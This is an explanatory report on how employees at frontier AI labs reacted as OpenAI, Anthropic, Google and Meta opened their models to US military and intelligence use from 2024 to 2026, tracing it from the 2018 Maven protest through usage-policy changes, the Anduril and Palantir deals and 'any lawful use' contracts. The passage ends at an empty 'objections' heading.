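# Staff reactions to the frontier AI labs' turn to defense work since 2024

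## The 2018 Maven protest and the rise and end of military-use bans

Between January 2024 and May 2026, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier labs, opened them to military use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted a ban on military work from its published rules. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, began supplying its model Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Google withdrew a promise not to build AI for weapons, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, let the US military and its contractors use its Llama models. The labs' main military customer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

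Many of the labs' employees had joined while the bans on military use were still in place. Some signed letters against the new defense work or resigned over it, and others came to support it. People usually compare these reactions to a 2018 protest at Google, when staff objected to a single Pentagon contract and the company gave it up.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up analysis of its drone footage, according to The Washington Times (2018). Google joined that September under an 18-month contract. Its image-recognition software classified the objects and people in the footage. Google said that the software only flagged images for a human to review, and that it would save lives and spare people tedious work. The New York Times, which broke the news of the protest in April 2018, noted that the Pentagon could also use such software to improve the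 targeting of drone strikes.

Gizmodo (2018) reported that many Google employees learned of the Maven contract only in late February 2018, when word of it spread inside the company. Opponents wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the text. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories made two arguments that came back eight years later. They granted that Greene's assurance excluded a few direct uses, but replied that the military could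 easily use the software for those tasks once it had it. They also argued that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work any less risky for Google.

The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in early April, nearly 4,000 in May and more than 4,000 by the start of June, the last figure from Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). About a dozen employees resigned. Their reasons are less well documented than the letter, because Gizmodo relied on unnamed employees who had resigned and on people who described an internal document in which those employees explained their decisions. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might end in killing, or that Google should do no military work at all. They also complained that executives had stopped listening to staff. Maven was not always the only cause, as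 Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its trouble over diversity also played a part.

Google at first defended the contract. Greene and others held sessions with speakers for and against it, and the company argued that it was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could keep using regardless of what Google did. On 1 June 2018, Greene told cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to people familiar with the meeting cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

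Staff had demanded that Google cancel the Maven contract immediately, but the company planned to let it expire in March 2019. Greene's division kept pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars. Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large military business, took up the work (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). By 2026, Palantir's Maven software included Anthropic's Claude (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*).

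### What the companies had promised

On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of rules for its AI work. Google's *AI Principles* contained seven general objectives and a list of applications that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", with an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
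- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

This was much narrower than the ban on all "warfare technology" in the staff letter. Maven might well have been allowed under it, since Google said the project's purpose was to flag images for people to look at, and whether that "directly" facilitates injury is open to argument. Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (news report, *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*). Google also warned in the document that the list might "evolve". The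 company removed the list in February 2025, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

Hassabis had earlier obtained a much broader promise from Google. When it bought DeepMind, the London AI lab he co-founded, in 2014, the lab's leaders made Google promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, told Hassabis that this had been a term of a signed contract, he did not dispute it. The promise weakened well before 2025. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide principles. In 2021 the lab's leaders tried and failed to win more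 autonomy, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain. By then Google's cloud business had military customers, and the software it sold them included DeepMind's technology.

In July 2018, individual researchers also signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals signed, according to Conn (2018), *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. Google DeepMind signed as an organization. Its three co-founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed individually, as did Google's Jeff Dean and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, according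 to Quartz.

The pledge covered a narrow class of weapons, which Conn defined as systems that can identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. This definition excluded the drones of the day, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could sell the Pentagon software for intelligence analysis, or even for choosing targets, without breaking the pledge, as long as a person authorized each killing. The pledge did not forbid agreements with the Pentagon as such, and Google and Musk's company SpaceX each reached one in 2026.

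OpenAI's rule was the plainest. Until 10 January 2024, its policy page prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). As written, the rule excluded any army as a customer, whether for paperwork or targeting. It is less clear how firmly OpenAI meant it, because in 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

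### Usage policies, classified networks and "any lawful use"

The page that OpenAI rewrote was a usage policy, a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. The company can change these rules when it likes and can grant a customer exceptions by contract. The Pentagon's contract therefore determines what it may do, even where the published policy differs, and the public rarely sees more than fragments of such contracts.

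To enforce any rule, a company has to see what its customers do. Requests to an online chatbot go to computers that the company runs or rents, so it can scan them for signs of misuse and close accounts. Even then, it may not see everything. Google employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into what government customers do on its cloud, and that checking for breaches of its rules might be impossible.

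A supplier normally can't see how its model is used on a classified network. The network has no connection to the public internet, and the model runs on machines inside it. Analysts' prompts and the model's responses may be secret, so those records stay inside too. Only people with a security clearance and a reason for access may see them, which excludes nearly everyone who built the model. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests before handing it over, and it can negotiate for its own cleared staff to work alongside the customer. Otherwise it has to rely on what the government tells it. Makers of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama are in much the same position wherever their models run, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers.

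The Pentagon sorts its networks by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7, a term Breaking Defense called semi-official, covers the most highly classified systems.

Because the supplier cannot monitor how its model is used, the wording of the contract matters more, and by 2026 the argument centered on the phrase "any lawful use". A clause with this phrase, or a variant such as "all lawful uses" or "any lawful purpose", lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further veto for the company. The clause makes a difference where the law permits uses that the company's own rules would forbid.

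In these disputes, a red line is a use that a company or its staff will not support whatever the customer or price. Two recur: mass domestic surveillance, meaning the bulk collection or analysis of data on a country's own residents without individual suspicion, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Surveillance is the standard example of how writing a red line into a contract differs from agreeing to any lawful use. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say that US authorities may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems. They say this amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans, even though several laws and the Fourth Amendment would seem to prohibit it. A company that objects can hold out for a prohibition in the contract,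 but once it has signed for any lawful use, it must hope that Congress or the courts change the law.

### The companies' steps, 2024 to 2026

In mid-2025 the Pentagon became a direct customer of several labs. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), a notice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, but not Meta, as recipients of contracts worth up to $200 million each, though the companies may receive far less.

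| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Deletes "military and warfare" from the uses its policy forbids, as The Intercept reported |
| August 2024 | Microsoft and Palantir | Join to offer AI services, with OpenAI's GPT-4 at their center, to US defense and intelligence agencies in classified settings, according to Lazzaro |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and their contractors |
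| November 2024 | Anthropic | Partners with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Partners with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military systems |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue, as Axios reported |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Receive Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each, by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's account |
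| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Refuses "any lawful use" terms, according to Nolan |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | Accept such terms for classified work, according to Nolan |
| Late April 2026 | Google | Accepts "any lawful purpose" terms for its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Nolan |
| 1 May 2026 | Eight companies | Have agreements to deploy AI on classified networks, the Pentagon announces |

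The announcement of 1 May 2026 first named seven companies, and Oracle joined them a few hours later. The release, which the Pentagon issued as the War Department, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection is a young company that builds open models and is backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. All eight are to provide their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and that others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose any sums or say when the models would be available.

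The announcement did not include two of the four frontier labs, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's absence was notable because Claude had been the first of the labs' models on the Pentagon's classified systems. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials labeled it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and the company sued. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on the day of the announcement that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible".

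Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements. She told DefenseScoop that they were "long overdue" and that much of the work the agreements would speed up is filling in forms and printing briefing papers. Pentagon staff already had AI models for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, a Level 5 platform that opened in December 2025. By the Pentagon's own count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used it within five months.

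Executives and officials took every step in the table. When the bans went, what did the people who build the models do?

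## OpenAI drops its ban and partners with Anduril, 2024

OpenAI was the first of the four labs to loosen its rules, and its employees mostly responded by asking what the ban on military use had covered, why the company had dropped it, and what limits the new defense work would have. The confusion started in 2023, when some employees found that the Pentagon was already testing the company's models through Microsoft while the ban was still in force.

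### The Pentagon's tests through Microsoft

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure OpenAI. In June 2023 it extended the service to its government cloud customers, including the Pentagon. They could use GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, to answer research questions, write code or summarize field reports. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, had confirmed that the center would experiment with the models.

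WIRED reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI employees had found out about the Pentagon's experiments in 2023. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the US government got access that year but did not say exactly when the Pentagon did, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. An official had confirmed the plan to test the models at the time.

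OpenAI's written policy excluded customers like the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) noted that the policy banned "military and warfare" uses and high-risk government decision-making, and warned that users could lose their accounts for repeated or serious violations. But a Pentagon office that used Azure was Microsoft's customer. Microsoft ran the models on its own infrastructure under its own terms of service, and told customers that any data they sent to the models would stay within Azure. OpenAI therefore had no account to close, and presumably could not see what the Pentagon was asking its models to do.

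Employees were understandably confused by this, because OpenAI talked about its rules as if they applied wherever its technology was used. In January 2024, for example, a spokesperson said the policy disallowed "any use of our technology, including by the military" for certain harmful ends. In practice the ban restricted only OpenAI's own sales, but an employee who read the policy page had little reason to suspect that the same model came under different rules when a customer bought it from Microsoft.

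In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps for the military and the spy agencies, said he expected tools like ChatGPT to help its analysts predict things they might not have thought of. Asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson only sent The Intercept a link to the policy. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, said that ethics guidelines of this kind set up "hostages to fortune", statements that may later cause trouble for the company that made them.

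The Intercept (2024) later reported that in October 2023 Microsoft had pitched the Pentagon on using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to train battlefield software. Microsoft said this was only a potential use and had not begun, although its presentation had labeled the use "common". OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch and had sold no tools to the Pentagon, and it pointed to its rule against weapons. OpenAI could truthfully deny selling to the Pentagon, but the denial settled little because a Pentagon center had access to its models through Microsoft.

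An official confirmed only one test, a small one at what is essentially a research library, and no public evidence links the 2023 experiments to combat. The gap in the policy became more important as Microsoft's service gained access to more sensitive networks. In 2025 the service received approval for top-secret work, which allowed Microsoft to advertise it for every level of US government classification.

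### The policy change of January 2024

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024, removing the phrase "military and warfare" but keeping a ban on weapons. Under the new policy, users could not "harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons given as an example. They also still could not use the service to injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. Because the policy now banned certain harms rather than all military use, an army could use ChatGPT for anything that did not count as harm, such as helping analysts interpret data or writing software, two examples that The Information gave that month.

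OpenAI explained the change twice. At first its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted a clearer, more readable page with universal principles that were easy to remember. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, which the outlet added to its article on 16 January, Felix said that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". He cited cybersecurity tools it planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said that one goal of the update was to make discussions about such uses possible. The second explanation was much more informative, because making the page more readable did not require deleting three of its plainest words.

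Outside experts quickly saw that the new wording left room for military work. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in autonomous-system safety, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", and much of what armies do is lawful. Suchman expected the change to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a "warfighting platform" while claiming no involvement in weapons, because the weapon is only one part of a system that also includes command and control. Much of the argument over the Anduril deal eleven months later was about the same issue.

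Several employees learned of the change from The Intercept's article, according to WIRED's 2026 report. The article appeared on 12 January, two days after OpenAI made the change without announcing it. Leaders discussed the change at an all-hands meeting only after the article was published.

The Maven protesters also heard the news late, but they had a specific contract to oppose. In January 2024, OpenAI staff had only a change of wording and a cybersecurity project that few people were likely to object to. That may be partly why no staff letter against the new wording is publicly known.

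Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and worked on these policies, has criticized them under her own name since leaving the company in June 2025. In her essay *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls a complete prohibition on military use when she joined in 2021 and describes the language that replaced it as "light on specifics, to put it mildly". She argues that frontier labs keep their policies vague to preserve their leaders' options, and that they should be more forthright with the public and "frankly, to their own employees". She writes that colleagues often asked her for "feedback" (her quotation marks) on military usage policies. Shoker wrote the essay in early 2026, during a much larger dispute, and says she drew only on public reporting, so it is better evidence of how an insider judged the policy than of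 what executives intended in 2024. She does not say that she left over military work.

### Preparing for defense customers

OpenAI spent the rest of 2024 gaining the people and contacts it needed to supply the government. It appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board, and hired Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon official, to build a national security policy team. Hoping to win Pentagon work, it also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly. In October, Dane Stuckey joined from Palantir as chief information security officer. Lazzaro observed that month that OpenAI was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year before.

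On 24 October, the day the White House released a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published a statement of its position. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology, with proper safeguards, could help them protect people, deter adversaries and prevent conflict. It listed work already under way: cyber defense with DARPA, paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. It suggested future uses in logistics, translation, summarizing documents, scientific research, and studying and reducing civilian harm.

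OpenAI also said in the statement that it would choose projects by having its product policy and national security teams check each proposed use against its usage policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These values are so general that it is hard to think of a plausible Pentagon project they would clearly exclude. The usage policies set a firmer limit, which OpenAI summarized as a ban on using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". The statement's examples did not include air defense. OpenAI promised "transparency and care" but described no role for outside reviewers or for employees outside the two teams.

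### The Anduril partnership

Six weeks later, on 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced they would work together on defenses against drones. Anduril sells weapons to militaries around the world, along with software that lets weapons act autonomously. The deal was OpenAI's first with a commercial weapons maker, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Bownds (2024) reproduced in *The Future of Warfare*. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

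Anduril's counter-drone systems detect an aircraft, track it and assess whether it is a threat. The military can then jam a threatening aircraft's signals, send another drone against it or bring it down by other means. OpenAI's models were to help with the earlier steps. The companies planned to train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, and to explore whether the models could combine urgent information quickly, reduce the load on human operators and give them a better picture of the situation. Defense One (2024) reported that the models would connect to Lattice, the software network that links Anduril's equipment, and that operators would use the models' output to make decisions.

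The companies ruled out using OpenAI's technology with Anduril's other weapons systems, as Somerville and Seetharaman (2024) reported in *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz*. Counter-drone defense was about the easiest place to begin for a lab whose rules had excluded all military work eleven months earlier. Drones had become a serious danger to soldiers, and the Pentagon used Anduril's systems to protect its installations.

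Other parts of the announcement defined the project more loosely. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the partnership's "initial focus", which leaves room for a later one. The press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), promised protection from drones "and other aerial devices". It also listed "legacy manned platforms", or older aircraft with people on board, among the threats that US and allied forces faced. The release then said the partnership would focus on counter-drone systems, so the phrase may have been only background, but it was odd to include it when announcing a project limited to unmanned aircraft.

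The deal was also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own policy. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and an interceptor that does so is a weapon by most definitions. The project complies with the policy only if the model that helps find and assess a target counts as separate from whatever brings it down. Suchman had rejected that separation in January, and Shoker also rejects it, arguing that the trigger is the part of an autonomous weapon that has least to do with AI. She advises readers to be wary when a company says its technology has no "offensive" use, and recalls that Google said much the same about Maven. The opposing view is also reasonable, since stopping an armed drone before it reaches a barracks saves lives, and few people would call that harm in the sense the policy intended. But the published policy contained no exception for defense, and employees had to work out for themselves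 how the company was now interpreting it.

### The internal debate

Employees began posting on OpenAI's internal forums on the day of the announcement. The Washington Post obtained some of the messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes its report. The messages are the best evidence of what staff thought, but the reports do not name the writers, and a selection cannot show how opinion was divided among the whole staff.

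Staff mainly doubted whether OpenAI could limit the technology to drone defense. They asked how the company would prevent its use against aircraft with people in them, or for other military purposes. Management replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems, but did not explain what would hold the two companies to that limit. Software that helps an operator spot an aircraft and judge its intentions may still be useful when the aircraft has a pilot. A contract can forbid that use, but staff could not read the contract, and OpenAI had published no way to check how soldiers used the finished system. The employees who questioned Google's assurances in 2018 had made a similar point about software that the military already possessed.

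Other messages were about how OpenAI had presented the deal. One employee thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about damage to its reputation. Several wanted more transparency, which OpenAI had promised in October. An employee could support defense work, such as protecting soldiers from drones, and still want to know who had approved the project, under what rules, and what would happen if Anduril asked for more.

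Some employees also doubted that the models were reliable enough for the military. Language models of the time often produced confident but false statements. In air defense, a missed drone can kill people on the ground, and a false alarm can lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft. Khlaaf had warned in January that such errors would make military operations imprecise and increase civilian casualties. Kathleen Hicks, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, said in November 2023 that most of the AI tools then on offer were not "technically mature enough" to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles. This objection could weaken as the models improved, unlike the objection to working with a weapons maker.

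More broadly, executives argued that it was crucial to give democratically elected governments the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Altman said that the company was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe". Some employees answered that the United States also supplies weapons to authoritarian allies.

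The executives claimed that rival states will build military AI whatever OpenAI does, and that supplying the US government puts the technology in democratic hands. In their reply, the employees questioned only the second claim. The press release referred to protecting "U.S. and allied" forces, and Anduril had customers abroad. If the finished system could be exported, its eventual users might not be democratic even though its first buyer was. OpenAI could have met the objection by stating which allies might receive the system, but it did not do so in the press release or the reported replies.

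Some staff supported the partnership. The reports cover their reasons in much less detail than the critics' objections, perhaps because employees who agree with a decision have less cause to write about it.

### What the dissent amounted to

WIRED reported in 2026 that a few dozen OpenAI employees had joined a Slack channel to discuss their concerns about the company's military work. This is the closest thing to a count of concerned employees, but it is unreliable, because some people may have joined out of curiosity and others with strong objections may have avoided a discussion that managers could read. It does show that the unease went beyond the handful of people whose messages reached the press.

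OpenAI turned down one offer of defense work, an invitation from Palantir to join its FedStart program. FedStart lets software companies run their products on Palantir infrastructure that is already approved for government use, which spares them much of the slow and expensive process of getting approval themselves. OpenAI refused because it considered the arrangement too risky, according to WIRED. Anthropic had accepted Palantir as a partner.

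No public evidence shows that staff objections influenced this refusal. It also did not fully keep OpenAI's technology from Palantir, which could still offer GPT-4 to defense agencies through its partnership with Microsoft. As in 2023, OpenAI's caution applied to its own contracts, while Microsoft could supply the same models for defense work that OpenAI would not take on itself.

In the Anduril debate, employees asked questions and requested information. No petition against the deal or resignation over it is publicly known. Many senior people left OpenAI in 2024. When Lazzaro looked at the departures in October, some had cited concerns about safety, but most had said only that they were pursuing new opportunities. She could not tell whether the company's military ambitions had played any part. Her article appeared before the Anduril announcement, so it cannot show whether anyone later left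 over the deal.

This reaction was milder than the Maven protest and the later reaction at OpenAI itself. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned publicly on "principle" in March 2026 over a new agreement with the Pentagon. The critics of the Anduril deal were responding to a narrower project, whose stated purpose was to protect soldiers. Much of their criticism also concerned the terms of the work and how little they knew about it, which a company can respond to without giving anything up.

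In December 2024 OpenAI executives responded quickly with explanations, but no change to the partnership was reported, and the company did not publish the contract. Employees got a larger part in the process only after the disputes of 2026. In July 2026 the company released its National Security Principles. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it prepared them by holding listening sessions across the company, involving staff from research, safety and other teams, and bringing in an outside expert, David Kris, for his independent judgment.

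## Anthropic sells Claude to intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, 2024–2025

Anthropic supplied its models for classified work through Palantir, whose FedStart program OpenAI had turned down as too risky. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021 to put safety first, and it employs many people from the AI safety community, the researchers and writers concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Only a few employees are known to have commented publicly on the partnership. They defended it, and others replied with objections, some of which look stronger now that Anthropic has described the arrangement in court.

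### How Claude reached classified networks

Palantir announced on 7 November 2024 that it was working with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Analysts would use Claude in Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects language models to an organization's own data. The platform accessed Claude through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models.

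Claude ran in an environment that Palantir operated with Amazon's support. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides and secures the Pentagon's networks, had accredited it at Impact Level 6, the level for secret data. Scientific American wrote that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, although Microsoft and Palantir had already announced a similar plan for GPT-4.

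The announcement listed Claude's tasks as processing large amounts of data quickly, finding patterns, and reviewing and preparing documents. It also said Claude would help officials make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations" while leaving the decisions to them. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave the example of an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now providing the same advantage to the US government "and its allies". The companies did not name the agencies or give a price.

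Office work of this kind can support almost anything an intelligence or defense agency does. Futurism noted that Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract earlier that year for the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets. It also asked how a chatbot that invents facts would fit into such work, and whether Anthropic was acting just for the money while it prepared to raise more funding.

### The exceptions to the usage policy

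Anthropic had changed its terms in June 2024, five months before the Palantir announcement. That month, *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two of the company's smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were available through Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies and its cloud for government customers. Anthropic's general usage policy would have barred much of the intelligence agencies' ordinary work, since it did not let civilian customers analyze foreign intelligence. Anthropic therefore wrote "contractual exceptions" for agencies it would select.

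The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. All its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A separate page of terms also restricted domestic surveillance.

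At first the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous the company judges it to be. Anthropic also promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly. It could adapt the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, and would consider, among other factors, the agency's willingness to keep talking with the company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still lets the company tailor restrictions for government customers by contract.

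This was more open than OpenAI's unannounced deletion of its military ban. Anthropic kept its general rules and told the public what kind of exception it was making. But the examples it chose were the most appealing uses of intelligence analysis. Analysis that gives early warning of troop movements can help a commander plan a strike as well as help a diplomat prevent a war. The ban on using Claude for weapons would presumably rule out asking it to choose a target, but it is much less clear that the ban would cover a summary of intelligence reports that an officer later used to choose one.

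### The government models and the Pentagon contract

In 2025 Anthropic built models called Claude Gov for national security agencies. The Pentagon began using them in March, and Anthropic announced them in June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments had access. It said the models understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in relevant languages, and "refuse less" when a user gives them classified material. Anthropic suggested using them for strategic planning, operational support and intelligence analysis.

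The clearest public account of Claude Gov's usage terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's later break with the Pentagon. According to the order, Claude Gov had its own addendum to the usage policy, which removed some of the restrictions that applied to civilian customers. The remaining rules would still have prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The court based this on a sworn declaration from Anthropic.

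Anthropic also expanded its unclassified work. In April 2025 it joined FedStart, which allowed agencies to use the Claude application on Google's cloud at Impact Level 5. In July it announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff. The following week it received its two-year Pentagon contract, its first directly with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on the Pentagon's own material, and help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries might use AI. In August it agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

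Anthropic lost some business and goodwill because of its restrictions. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*, citing Semafor, reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it did not allow domestic surveillance. The rule affected agencies such as the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement and annoyed the Trump administration. This is good evidence that Anthropic enforced at least one of its published limits when it knew about the request in advance.

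Other limits were loosening. In October 2025, Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) reported four planned changes, based on a single unnamed source:

- Customers such as the Pentagon could use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, with a human involved, where before they had used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats.
- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it.
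- Customers could use it to write war-game scenarios and military training materials.
- Agencies could experiment with possible future uses in closed test environments, which Anthropic had previously restricted.

The source said that models had become more capable and reliable, making it possible to expand their use safely. Anthropic did not respond to Axios, but its later statements fit the report. By March 2026 Anthropic was saying it was "very proud" of its work with the Pentagon, which included operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists both offensive and defensive cyber operations among Claude's defense applications. Few readers of Anthropic's terms in June 2024 would have guessed that they could allow offensive hacking, though the company could reply that a lawful US military operation is not "malicious", the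 word used in those terms.

When the Pentagon asked in the fall of 2025 to use Claude for "all lawful uses", Anthropic says it substantially agreed, except for autonomous weapons without human oversight and mass domestic surveillance. The negotiation ended in the rupture of 2026, so this offer never became the general rule. But in little more than a year, Anthropic had gone from barring any design or use of weapons to insisting on these two much narrower limits.

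### What employees said in public

Evan Hubinger gave the fullest public defense of the Palantir partnership by an Anthropic employee. He led a team that stress-tests the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. He posted the defense as a comment on a forum popular with the AI safety community, after someone asked whether he supported the deal. He said he had run the comment by Anthropic first and that the views were his alone.

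Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright about this internally" and that the news had not surprised him. He thought the partnership was good. He argued that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to deal with the US government because it is such an important actor, and that trying to keep it from using AI at all would not work. He granted that a company should think very carefully before crossing some lines, but using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to him.

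He also warned against what he called "Everything-Bagel AI Safety". The phrase adapts the journalist Ezra Klein's criticism of "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of adding so many worthy goals to a project that it fails at its main one. Hubinger worried that people would no longer be satisfied with a lab that focused on preventing catastrophe, and would also expect it to prevent every possible government misuse of its models. His argument assumes the two are separate problems, which several people who replied to him did not accept.

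A second Anthropic employee joined the discussion after a commenter pointed out that nothing in the announcement limited the partnership to intelligence analysis. The employee said they had checked internally that the June terms still applied, which "felt personally important," and quoted the published exceptions and the remaining restrictions. This suggests that at least one employee wanted more assurance than the announcement gave, and that an employee could ask about the terms and get an answer. It is unclear from the comment whether the employee read the contract or relied on a colleague who had.

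In these accounts, Anthropic's staff were better informed than OpenAI's were in January 2024. Hubinger knew about the Palantir deal in advance, and Anthropic had published its exceptions in June. But two people's accounts cannot show how widely Anthropic shared the details.

### The objections

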